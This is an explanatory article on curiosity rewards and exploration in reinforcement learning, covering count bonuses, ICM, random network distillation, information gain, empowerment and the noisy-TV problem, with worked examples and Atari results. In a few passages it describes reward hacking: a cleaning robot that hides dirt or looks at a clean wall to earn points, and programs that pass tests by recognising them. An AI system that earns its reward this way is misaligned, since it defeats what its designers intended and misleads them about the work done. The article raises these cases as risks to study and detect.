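# Curiosity and exploration in reinforcement learning agents, and what an unbounded solution set does to the search

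## The exploration problem and three kinds of unbounded solution set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results, without being shown the right action. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) identify two features that distinguish it from other kinds of learning. The program searches by trial and error, and the score for an action may arrive long afterward. The program learns only about the actions it takes, so how it explores determines which solutions it can find. Exploring well is an old problem, and it gets harder when there are more possible solutions than the program could ever try.

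### Agent, state, action, reward, policy

We can define the terms with a small example, a corridor with 20 locked doors in a row. Four keys hang beside each door, and only one opens it. Using a wrong key sends the visitor back to the first door. The only prize is behind the twentieth door.

The *agent* is the program that makes the choices, and the *state* is the situation it is in, here the door in front of it. An *action* is one of the available choices, here one of the four keys. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action, here 1 for opening the last door and 0 for everything else. Researchers call this an *extrinsic reward* because it comes from the task itself. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action from what it has observed, written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. A try, called an *episode* in the literature, runs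 from the first door until the agent picks a wrong key or reaches the prize. Learning means finding a policy that earns as much reward as possible, which in the corridor means picking the right key at all 20 doors.

Theorists call this corridor the "combination lock" and use it as a standard hard case. *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a version with any number of actions, one right action in each state, a return to the start after a wrong one, and a reward only at the end. In that version, even the right action sends the agent back with a small probability ε. If ε were 5 per cent at each of 20 doors, an agent with a perfect policy would reach the reward in only 36 per cent of its tries (0.95²⁰). The agent would also have to test each key several times, because a single failure would no longer prove that a key was wrong.

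### Exploring and exploiting

Every action an agent takes exploits, explores, or does both. *Exploiting* means doing what has produced the most reward so far, and *exploring* means trying something else to learn whether it produces more. Sutton and Barto describe this as a dilemma because an agent must explore to discover better actions but must also exploit to benefit from what it has learned.

Suppose one of the wrong keys at the first door also opens a drawer with a coin in it, worth a reward of 0.01, before the try ends. An agent that finds the coin early and exploits it from then on will earn about 10 over 1,000 tries. A second agent ignores the coin and works through the keys door by door, recording which ones failed. It fails at most three times at each door, so it finds the full sequence after no more than 60 failed tries and earns at least 940. The usual measure of such losses is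 *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with a stated reference policy, usually the best one. Compared with a perfect policy, which would earn 1,000, the coin collector's regret is about 990 and the explorer's is at most 60.

The answer depends on how many tries remain, because a discovery is worth more when there are more tries left to use it. With only 20 left, the door-by-door search has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching the prize, while the coin gives 0.20 for certain.

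### Why random action fails when reward is sparse

Without the coin, the reward is zero everywhere except at the last door. Researchers call this a *sparse reward*, meaning an extrinsic reward that is zero almost everywhere, so that random behaviour rarely reaches it. The agent may wander for a very long time with nothing to guide it. Sutton and Barto trace this problem to Marvin Minsky, who named it the "plateau problem" in 1961.

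In the corridor, the agent has 4 actions at each of 20 steps, so there are 4^20 = 1,099,511,627,776 possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, and only one works. An agent that picks actions at random succeeds on each try with probability p = 1/4^20. Let E be the expected number of tries until the first success. The agent always spends one try, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start over, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, or about 1.1 trillion tries. A simulator that runs a thousand tries a second would need about 35 years, and a physical robot that takes a minute per try would need about two million. If the agent had no sign of where a sequence went wrong, never repeating a failed sequence would only halve the average, to about 550 billion tries.

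Many learning systems explore in roughly this way. A common default, ε-greedy, takes the action with the best record most of the time and a random action otherwise (here ε is the share of random actions, unrelated to the bad luck in the lock). Before the first success, every key in the corridor has the same record, zero, so the "best" action is also an arbitrary pick. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that how well ε-greedy works depends heavily on the length of the task. When each round involves a single choice, it still learns, though more slowly than the best methods. In a combination lock, the number of tries it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

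The door-by-door search avoids this because the agent can observe which door it has reached, even though reaching it pays nothing. For H doors and A keys at each, the search needs at most H(A − 1) + 1 tries. In the corridor, that is 61 tries and at most 650 actions in total. Adding a door multiplies the random agent's expected number of tries by four, but adds only three to the door-by-door agent's worst case. Foster and Rakhlin prove more generally that methods that use what they have seen so far to direct their exploration keep regret polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps.

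So sparse reward is mostly a problem for an agent that learns from reward alone. Giving the agent a small extra reward at every door works if the designer knows in advance which events mark progress, but in most tasks worth automating the designer does not. Sutton and Barto also warn that extra rewards for subgoals can lead an agent to behave quite differently from what the designer wanted, and even to miss the overall goal. A *curiosity reward* (or intrinsic reward) is a more general attempt to guide the agent with extra reward. The learning system itself computes this reward for experience that is new, surprising or informative, so nobody has to list the events that mark progress beforehand.

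### What "unbounded" can mean

The *solution set* is all the behaviours or answers that an agent could produce and be scored on. People call it unbounded for three different reasons, and a remedy for one kind of unboundedness does little for the others.

**More candidates than trials.** The simplest exploration problem is a *bandit*, a repeated choice among options (*arms*) whose rewards are unknown, named after slot machines. Textbook bandits have few arms and many rounds, so the agent can try every arm. In *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, Carpentier and Valko (2015) study the case where there are too many arms to try each even once. Their example is a biologist looking for the single biomarker that performs best on average among too many to test. They point out that the theory is also useful for finite but extremely large sets, which is what "unbounded" usually means in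 applied work. The corridor is such a set, with 1.1 trillion sequences. A million tries would cover less than a millionth of them, so it hardly matters whether the set is infinite. Size alone does not make a search hopeless, though. If half of all sequences opened the last door, a random agent would need two tries on average.

**Unbounded rewards.** *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a student who is paid for guessing the digits of π. Each day the student submits a string of digits of any length. If it matches the opening digits of π exactly, the teacher pays the student, and pays more for a longer string. If it contains an error, the student pays a penalty, which also grows with length. No matter how many digits the student has worked out, a longer correct string would pay more. The paper defines rewards as bounded if a single number exceeds the expected reward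 of every action, and unbounded otherwise.

An infinite set of options can still have a ceiling on its scores. A dial that turns to any angle has infinitely many settings, but if the score always lies between 0 and 1, a search that has found 0.99 can gain at most 0.01 more. A finite set of options always has a ceiling if each option has a finite expected reward, because one of them is best. Without a ceiling, the case for stopping changes, because the gain from further search need not shrink as the agent improves. Whether a real task has a ceiling can be a matter of judgement. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers might not have one, because a ceiling would imply a known upper limit on human satisfaction. They do not claim to have measured this.

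**No boundary around what the designer intended.** Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point for every minute in which its camera shows no dirt. It can clean the floor, push the dirt under a carpet, or turn to face a clean wall, and all three earn the same points. An *intended solution* is one that earns the reward in a way the designer would accept, and the score does not distinguish it from the others. The designer can forbid the carpet and the wall, but that leaves whatever nobody has thought of yet. Forbidding everything unforeseen would not work either, because Sutton and Barto note that an unexpected behaviour sometimes solves the problem in a good new way. The problem arises here with only three candidates, but a wider search raises the risk because it gives the agent more chances to find *reward hacking*, a solution that earns the reward in a way the designer did not intend.

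A single task can combine these. An agent that earns its reward by writing programs that pass a list of tests has more possible programs to choose from than it could ever run. Some of these programs pass by recognising the tests.

### What a prior does to the search

A *prior* is whatever makes an agent favour some solutions before it has evidence from the task. A designer can build it in, the agent can acquire it from earlier learning, or a statistician can state it as a set of probabilities. Priors often go unnoticed because they seem natural. For example, an engineer who tests a dial at ten evenly spaced settings and treats them as representative of the whole range is assuming that neighbouring settings score alike.

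If two of the four keys at each door in the corridor are brass and two are steel, a designer who believes that only brass keys open doors can rule out two of the four actions at each step. This reduces the number of sequences from about 1.1 trillion to 2^20 = 1,048,576. At a minute per try, a random search on a physical robot, which was impractical before, would take about two years. In a fast simulator, it would take under twenty minutes.

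If the belief is wrong at even one door, none of the remaining million sequences works. A rule with a 95 per cent chance of being right at each door, independently of the others, has only a 36 per cent chance of being right at all 20. The failure is hard to detect from the reward, because the agent gets zero whether it has been unlucky or is searching a set with no solution in it. A random search among the brass keys would have to fail about 3.1 million times before the chance of such a run under a correct rule fell to 5 per cent.

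A softer prior takes more tries when the rule holds, but it can still succeed when the rule has exceptions. Suppose the agent picks a brass key with probability 90 per cent at each door and a steel key with probability 10 per cent. If the rule is right everywhere, the expected number of tries rises from about 1 million to about 8.6 million. Each door at which the rule is wrong multiplies that figure by nine, so one exception means about 78 million tries, whereas the strict rule would never succeed. The soft prior still needs fewer tries than no prior at all when there are exceptions at up to five doors, but it needs more when there are six or more.

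How the agent explores also affects how much harm a bad prior can do. The brass rule cuts the door-by-door search from at most 61 tries to at most 21, a much smaller reduction than the random agent gets. But if the rule is wrong at some door, the agent detects and locates the mistake as soon as both brass keys fail there.

### The order in which the decisions arise

A practitioner who needs an agent to explore usually starts with the reward. If it is sparse, the agent may also need a curiosity reward, and the practitioner then has to watch for signs that this extra reward is drawing the agent towards things that teach it nothing. The next step is to consider priors, meaning the assumptions people bring to a new task, how far those assumptions narrow the search, and how to give an agent similar ones. If the solution set is still too large to cover, the practitioner has to choose which part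 of it to sample and then when to stop. Language models need separate treatment because their training starts from a model that already strongly favours some answers over others, and Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear what role deliberate exploration will play in systems built on such models. Finally, the practitioner has to check whether the designer would accept the solutions that earned the reward.

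## Choosing and computing a curiosity reward

A curiosity reward changes the number that the agent learns from. At every step the agent receives

total reward = extrinsic reward + η × curiosity reward

where η (eta) is a weight that the designer sets. The rest of the learning algorithm can stay as it was, because it treats the sum like any other reward. In the corridor of 20 locked doors, everything the agent learns before it opens the last door comes from the second term.

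The curiosity bonus's weight, η, matters as much as its formula. Suppose the first sight of a new door earns a curiosity reward of 1. With η = 0.005, the door adds 0.005 to the total, half the reward for the coin in the drawer, and an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the coin. With η = 0.1, the door adds ten times the coin's reward. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that most methods do nothing to keep the bonus consistent with the long-term extrinsic return. It describes one earlier remedy, which trains a family of policies, each with a different bonus strength, and combines them.

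### One training loop

The procedure that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, published for their own bonus serves as a template for most of the others. It repeats five steps:

1. **Act.** The agent follows its current policy for a fixed number of steps (128 in their experiments, in each of 128 parallel copies of a game) and stores what it saw, did and earned.
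2. **Compute the bonus.** The curiosity model scores each new observation.
3. **Normalise it.** The program divides the bonuses by a running estimate of how much their discounted sums vary. Raw prediction errors differ widely between games and between stages of training, so without this step a value of η that suits one game would not suit the next.
4. **Update the policy.** The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more total reward than expected.
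5. **Update the curiosity model.** The model trains on the same experience, so similar observations earn less next time.

Step 2 has to come before step 5, or the curiosity model would already have learned the observations it is meant to score. The bonus for a new room disappears once the curiosity model (step 5) has learned the room, so the policy (step 4) has to learn the way there first. Burda and colleagues therefore trained their curiosity model on only a quarter of the experience when they ran 128 copies of a game, and on about 3 per cent when they ran 1,024.

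### Counts and pseudo-counts

The oldest family of curiosity rewards gives the agent a bonus for going where it has seldom been. If N is the number of times the agent has taken an action in a state, a standard bonus is β/√N, with β a constant. The square root is used because the uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) note in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that, with a bonus of this form, there is a proven limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. Counting requires states that recur, but an agent that sees camera images or game screens almost never meets exactly the same one twice. Nearly every count is therefore zero, and the counts do not distinguish a new room from a familiar one in slightly different light.

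Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*, which they derive from a density model, a program that assigns a probability to each observation on the basis of what it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives an observation, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same observation after training on it once more. If the model behaved like a simple tally, with N̂ sightings out of n̂, those probabilities would be

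ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1).

These are two equations with two unknowns. The first gives n̂ = N̂/ρ, and putting that into the second gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

A familiar observation hardly changes the model, so ρ′ − ρ is small and the pseudo-count is large.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3. The model adds one to each label's tally before turning the tallies into probabilities. After t observations, N of them with a given label, the model gives that label a probability of ρ = (N + 1)/(t + 4). One more sighting would raise this to ρ′ = (N + 2)/(t + 5). The pseudo-count formula then gives exactly N + 1, whatever t is. At the start, for example, ρ is 0.25 and ρ′ is 0.4, so N̂ = 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 1. The bonus 1/√(N + 1) is therefore 1 the first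 time a label appears, 0.5 after three sightings and 0.1 after 99.

An ordinary count would have worked as well with four labels. The pseudo-count is useful when the density model generalises, so a new screen that resembles many old ones gets a high pseudo-count. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, even though the screen shared most of its pixels with earlier ones. It then rose with the real count. But it was only a fraction of the real count, so it ranks observations by familiarity better than it measures how often they occurred.

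The density model must never assign an observation a lower probability after seeing it, or the pseudo-count turns negative. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple 2016 model with a neural network called PixelCNN. It adds that the theory also requires the model's rate of learning to decay over time.

The best-known test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps through 24 rooms on the first level. Most published agents had scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.05 once the pseudo-count N̂ reaches 1. Within 50 million frames their agent had learned to pass through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames. They also tested a second learning algorithm, A3C, on 60 games. It clearly improved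 on random play in 45 of them without the bonus and in 50 with it.

### Prediction error in learned features

The second family of curiosity rewards uses prediction error. A *forward model* predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action, and the bonus is the size of the error. New situations produce large errors, which shrink as the model learns.

The difficulty is deciding what the model should predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model can predict every pixel of the leaves, so an agent that gets its bonus for errors in predicting pixels will keep watching them, even though they don't affect it. They wanted the agent to attend to things it can control and things that can affect it, and to ignore everything else.

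Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), has three trained parts. An encoder φ turns each image into a short list of numbers, its features. An *inverse model* looks at the features of two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. The forward model predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the action. The bonus at time t is

curiosity reward = ½ ‖φ̂(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

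where φ̂ is the prediction and the double bars measure the distance between the two lists. If the model predicts the features (0.2, 0.5) and the encoder then produces (0.6, 0.8), the bonus is ½ × (0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.125.

The encoder is trained to produce features from which the inverse model can recover the agent's action. The position of a leaf does not help with that, so training does not push the encoder to keep it. If the features omit it, the forward model makes no errors about leaves and the agent gets no bonus for watching them. The inverse task also keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same features, which would make prediction perfect and the bonus zero.

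The filter only approximates its aim. The agent should attend to a vehicle that could hit it, but the vehicle's position may carry no information about the agent's last action, so the encoder could discard it along with the leaves. The filter can also let through randomness that the agent's own actions trigger, which is one way the noisy-TV problem in the next section arises.

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, in a 3-D maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing, and earned 1 point for finding a vest within 2,100 steps and 0 otherwise. They varied the difficulty by changing where the agent started. The shortest route to the vest took about 270 steps in the "sparse" version and about 350 in the "very sparse" version. They compared A3C with ε-greedy exploration, A3C with ICM, and A3C with a bonus for errors in predicting pixels.

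In the sparse version, A3C without a curiosity bonus never found the vest, while both curious agents learned to. When the experimenters replaced 40 per cent of the image with white noise, the ICM agent still reached a perfect score and the pixel-predicting agent did much worse. In the very sparse version, only ICM succeeded, in two of its three runs (reported as 66 per cent). An extra reward was not enough by itself, since no agent given random numbers as its bonus reached the goal.

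The second test was the video game Super Mario Bros, with no extrinsic reward. The curious agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing anything new. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. It never reached the far side, so it never received a curiosity bonus for crossing.

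Results on the later levels were mixed. An agent that had practised on level 1 and then trained on level 2 covered an average distance of 466, against 400 for an agent that started from scratch with the same number of steps on level 2. On level 3, the practised policy covered 319 without further training, but only about 98 after more training on curiosity alone. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard point and had already learned everything before it, so it received almost no bonus and its policy decayed. A designer who trains on curiosity alone should save copies of the policy during training, since the last one need not be the best.

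### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues found a way to get a prediction error without predicting the future. They created a neural network with random weights, the *target*, and never trained it. A second network, the *predictor*, learned to reproduce the target's output for the observations the agent had met. The bonus for an observation x is

curiosity reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor. The target's output means nothing in itself. It serves as an arbitrary question with a fixed answer, and the predictor answers well only for observations like those it has trained on. This is random network distillation (RND).

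The curiosity reward would vanish if the predictor learned to copy the target everywhere, because nothing would then look new. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and measured its error on unseen images of that digit. The error fell steadily as the number of examples rose, so the predictor had not learned to copy the target on images unlike its training data.

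A forward model can predict badly because it has seen too little data, because the outcome is random, because it lacks information or capacity, or because training went badly. Only the first is a reason to explore. Random network distillation (RND) avoids the second and third because its target network's output is deterministic and the designer can give the predictor enough capacity to represent it. Computing the bonus takes only one extra pass of a batch through a network. RND does depend on careful scaling of the observations, because the target network cannot adapt. If the inputs vary too little, the target's output hardly changes from one observation to the next.

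Burda and colleagues also had their agent estimate future extrinsic reward and future curiosity reward separately, then add the estimates. This let them treat the end of a game differently for each. The curiosity estimate continued past a "game over", so that the agent would risk a dangerous jump to see what lay on the other side. The extrinsic estimate stopped there, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat. Separate estimates also allowed different *discount factors*, which set how much a delayed reward counts. A factor of 0.99 reduces a reward 100 steps away to 37 per cent of its value, and 0.999 reduces it to 90 per cent. The best results came from 0.999 for extrinsic reward and 0.99 for curiosity.

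After nearly 2 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points. The same learning algorithm without a bonus (PPO, a common method for training policies) averaged 2,497. An average human player scores 4,753, and the best earlier result that Burda and colleagues compared against was 3,700. They report that RND was the first method to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. An agent identical to RND except for its forward-model bonus reached only 400 points, because it found a source of randomness and stayed there.

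Results on the other five games they tried were uneven. RND clearly beat PPO on Venture and Private Eye, though on Private Eye it scored 8,666 against a human average of 69,571. It was close to PPO on Gravitar and Solaris, and on Pitfall! neither found any positive reward. Results also varied widely between random seeds when the group reran its best setting with ten seeds instead of five. They thought this was probably due to early choices such as going left or right from the first room. The next section covers later Atari comparisons that help show how far these gains extend.

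Burda and colleagues describe RND as good at local exploration, such as finding out what an object does, but unable to handle long-term plans. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to save two keys for a pair of doors at the end instead of using them on nearer doors that give an immediate reward. The bonus for saving the keys was too small, and the agent did it only rarely and by luck.

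### Disagreement, information gain and learning progress

The bonuses described so far use novelty or error as a sign that there is something to learn. Three others are meant to measure the learning more directly.

*Ensemble disagreement* trains several forward models on the same task, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, and pays the agent for the spread of their predictions. With K models whose predictions are f₁ to f_K and whose average is f̄,

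curiosity reward = (1/K) × (‖f₁ − f̄‖² + … + ‖f_K − f̄‖²).

Early in training, three models predicting a coin toss, where 1 is heads and 0 is tails, might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The bonus is the variance of these predictions, 0.06. After many tosses of a fair coin, all three predict about 0.5 and the bonus is close to zero, although each prediction is still off by about 0.5 on every toss. A bonus based on squared prediction error would stay at about 0.25 per toss. The ensemble method requires training K models instead of one. Burda and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the RND error estimates the spread of an ensemble using two networks.

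*Information gain* is the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If q is the probability the agent gave each hypothesis before the observation and p the probability it gives afterwards, the gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

curiosity reward = Σ p × log₂(p / q),

summed over the hypotheses and measured in bits. At a door in the corridor, an agent that knows nothing gives each of the four keys a probability of ¼. If the first key fails, the other three rise to ⅓ each, and the gain is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. If the first key works, the gain is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Whatever order the agent tries the keys in, the gains at one door add up to exactly 2 bits by the time it has identified the right one, and then the bonus stops.

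Rewarding *surprise*, the improbability of an outcome, would give the same numbers in the corridor as rewarding information gain, because the keys behave the same way every time. The two rewards differ when outcomes are random. A fair coin toss always carries 1 bit of surprise, but the agent gains no information from it once it knows the coin is fair.

Information gain requires explicit probabilities over hypotheses, and Bellemare and colleagues call it impractical to compute for complex models. They connect it to counting through the *prediction gain*, log ρ′ − log ρ, which can be computed from the density model alone. They prove that information gain is at most the prediction gain, which is at most 1/√N̂. A pseudo-count bonus therefore encourages at least as much exploration as one based on information gain. They also conclude from earlier theory that a bonus proportional to immediate information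 gain shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal exploration.

*Learning progress* pays for improvement in the agent's predictions. If the error on some event is e before an update of the model and e′ after it, then

curiosity reward = e − e′.

A curiosity reward can be the decrease in the agent's prediction error, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.3. A task that the agent has mastered gives no reward, and neither does pure noise, since its error never falls. Burda and colleagues trace both this reward and the one based on the error itself to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who published a paper on each in 1991.

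Learning progress has been hard to compute. The program has to evaluate the model before and after each update on the same data, and a single update changes a large network so little that the difference is small and noisy. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to compute it, and a year later Burda and colleagues still considered such methods hard to scale. Interest has since returned, and *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) cites work from 2025 and 2026 that makes curiosity robust to noise by rewarding progress instead of raw error.

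### Empowerment

*Empowerment* concerns control. It measures how much the agent's choice of actions can influence what it observes later:

empowerment of a state = the maximum of I(actions; later observation),

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other, and the maximum runs over all the ways of choosing the actions. If four actions lead with certainty to four different rooms, the state has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four lead to the same room, it has none.

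This bonus would be of little use in the corridor. At every door, one key leads forward and three lead back to the start, so the choice of key has two possible outcomes and the one-step empowerment is 1 bit. The agent therefore does not increase its bonus by advancing. Empowerment also does not fade as a state becomes familiar, so it rewards staying in control more than finding things out. Computing it requires a model of where each action leads, which an agent does not have when it starts exploring.

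*Skill discovery* methods apply the same idea to whole policies. The best known, DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), gives the agent a random label at the start of each run and rewards it for visiting states from which an observer could infer the label. The agent learns a set of clearly different behaviours, which is useful when the designer does not yet know the task.

### Choosing among the families

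The families differ in what the designer has to supply and in what makes the bonus fade.

| Family | What it needs | When the bonus fades |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and pseudo-counts | States that recur, or a density model | After repeated visits |
| Prediction error (ICM) | An encoder, an inverse model and a forward model | When outcomes become predictable |
| RND | Two networks and well-scaled observations | When the predictor has trained on similar observations |
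| Ensemble disagreement | Several forward models | When the models agree, even about a random outcome |
| Information gain | Probabilities over hypotheses | When observations no longer change them |
| Learning progress | Errors before and after each update | When the model stops improving |
| Empowerment | A model of what actions lead to | It need not fade |

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study, is the broadest comparison of what these rewards achieve. The researchers wrote a program that generates small artificial worlds with different numbers of states, amounts of randomness and patterns of connection, then ran agents in them that differed only in their curiosity reward. The six rewards were novelty (rarely visited states), surprise, information gain, a simplified form of empowerment, surprise combined with varied behaviour, and a reward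 for reaching states that are hard to get to from elsewhere.

Each agent was scored on three objectives. With few exceptions, information gain was best for discovering all the states and for building an accurate model of the world, and novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. Visiting states evenly matters when the world changes, because a reward may appear later in a place the agent has already seen. The ranking depended heavily on the structure of the world, but a combination of information gain and novelty came close to the best result on all three objectives and also did very well at collecting extrinsic reward.

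Unlike most real agents, these could list every state, count every transition exactly and plan with the resulting model. The study therefore gives good evidence about which quantity to reward, but much less about which one a neural network can estimate from images. When a network has to make that estimate, a reward that is better in principle may work less well than one that is easier to compute.

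Viteri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about information gain by mathematical proof. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but permanently switches off a display, or keep the display, which shows random digits and colours from which it learns nothing. An agent that maximises the pseudo-count bonus over 64 steps or more always keeps the display, because the display produces more variety. Maximising surprise or empowerment leads to the same choice. An agent that maximises information gain over any finite number of steps inspects the machine. These results concern agents that maximise each reward perfectly, in a world designed to distinguish the rewards, so they show what a reward can favour but not how often this causes problems in practice.

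This result is consistent with Gruaz and colleagues' finding that novelty is useful. Novelty works well for keeping an agent moving through its world but poorly for getting it to give up variety for a single informative observation, which is a reason to combine novelty with information gain. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds novelty and surprise for agents that learn from images, and uses the sum both as a bonus and to choose which stored experiences the agent should learn from again. Surprise is easier to compute than information gain, but it does not fade when outcomes are random, so using it instead loses part of what made the combination work in the simulations.

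In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents with the same simulated fruit-fly body, network design and training budget on 20 different curiosity rewards, including ICM, RND, disagreement, learning progress and several forms of empowerment. DIAYN gave the closest match to the behaviour and brain activity of real flies, while some of the other rewards produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. The results show how much the choice of reward alone can change what an agent does, but they don't show that DIAYN explores best, because the study measured resemblance to flies and not success at a task.

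On this evidence, a designer whose agent has a manageable list of states should start with information gain plus a count bonus. For images in a mostly predictable environment, RND needs the least computation. Disagreement or learning progress is worth the extra computation where outcomes are random, and skill discovery is suitable when there is no task yet. With any of these methods, the designer should also train an agent with η = 0, using the same budget and several random seeds. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning* notes that results with these bonuses depend strongly on implementation details, so a published ranking may not hold for another program.

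### Switching instead of adding

Every method described so far adds curiosity to reward. Peterson and Verstynen argue in a 2022 preprint, *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, that this is a mistake. In their view, the dilemma arises only because exploring and exploiting are both supposed to serve the same goal, collecting reward. They propose treating learning and reward as separate goals, each with its own policy. The agent follows the curious policy when the expected value of information exceeds the expected value of reward, and the reward-seeking policy otherwise.

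They define the value of information as the amount by which an observation changes the agent's memory. In the version they tested, the agent compares only its last two payoffs. It seeks reward if

last reward ≥ last information value − η,

and explores otherwise. Here η is a boredom threshold and not the weight from the additive recipe. It keeps the agent from chasing trivial or endless novelty. The curious policy always takes the most informative action and never acts at random, since random actions would add uncertainty to a search meant to reduce it.

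Peterson and Verstynen compared this agent with seven others on several bandit tasks. It matched or beat them, mostly by small margins, even though its exploration ignored reward. The other strategies did little better than chance on a deceptive task in which reward first declined for 20 steps. The switching agent also lost less when the agents' settings were badly tuned, which may be its main practical attraction. In a simulated search for 20 targets on a grid, it reached the same final score as an agent that mixed reward and curiosity, but sooner.

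The case rests on two conjectures, that information and reward are equally important and that curiosity is enough for all exploration. The proof of optimality depends on the first conjecture and shows that the rule maximises a total that includes either the information or the reward from each step, whichever is larger. A designer who cares only about reward has no reason to maximise that total.

The rule also has to compare bits with points. Suppose the agent in the corridor tries the coin key first. It gains 0.415 bits and 0.01 points, so with a threshold near zero it goes on exploring, as it should. If every reward is multiplied by 100, the coin is worth 1 point and the prize 100. The task is the same, but 1 is more than 0.415, so the agent switches to seeking reward and returns to the coin. Each repeat earns 1 point and gives it no new information, so it never leaves. Someone still has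 to decide how many points a bit is worth, which η sets in the additive recipe.

The tested rule also doesn't account for how much time is left. With only 20 tries remaining, the coin is the better choice, but the switching agent would search anyway, because it still gains more bits of information from each new key than it would gain points from the coin.

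## Detecting when a curiosity reward misleads the agent

An agent's total reward can rise while the agent gets no closer to its goal, because the total includes the curiosity reward. To notice this, a designer has to log the extrinsic and curiosity rewards separately, along with how many different states the agent visits in each stretch of training and how often it chooses each action. Bellemare and colleagues kept part of this record for Montezuma's Revenge by reading the agent's room number from the game's memory at every step and averaging the visits to each room over every million frames. After 50 million frames, the agent with an exploration bonus had seen 15 rooms, while the agent without the bonus had seen two.

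### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose a screen beside the first door in the corridor shows a random 0 or 1 whenever the agent presses a button. As with the coin toss in the previous section, a forward model's squared error stays at 0.25. The agent gets a bonus of 1 when it first sees a door and less on each later visit, so the doors soon give almost no bonus, while the screen still gives 0.25 for every press. An agent that seeks prediction error will end up at the screen. This is the *noisy-TV problem*, in which a curious agent is drawn to randomness that stays surprising but from which it learns nothing.

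The best-known test of this problem is part of a much larger experiment. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros and several 3-D mazes and robot tasks. The bonus was the error in predicting features of the next observation, with the features taken from either ICM's inverse model or a fixed random network. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn to survive from that signal alone.

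Agents with ICM's features outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, losing brings back the full wall that the agent has seen many times, so a curious agent keeps the ball in play. In two-player Pong with curious agents on both sides, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke down. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often matches the score because game designers reward people for finding new things. If so, the result applies less to practical tasks, since few of them are designed that way. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random play.

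The group did not see the noisy-TV problem in any of these games, so they built a test for it. They used a maze of nine rooms, with a reward only in the room farthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both kinds of features, although in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

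True randomness is only one reason an agent gets stuck. According to the same study, it also gets stuck if its model is too small to learn a pattern, its learning algorithm is poor, or it cannot see the information that would make an outcome predictable.

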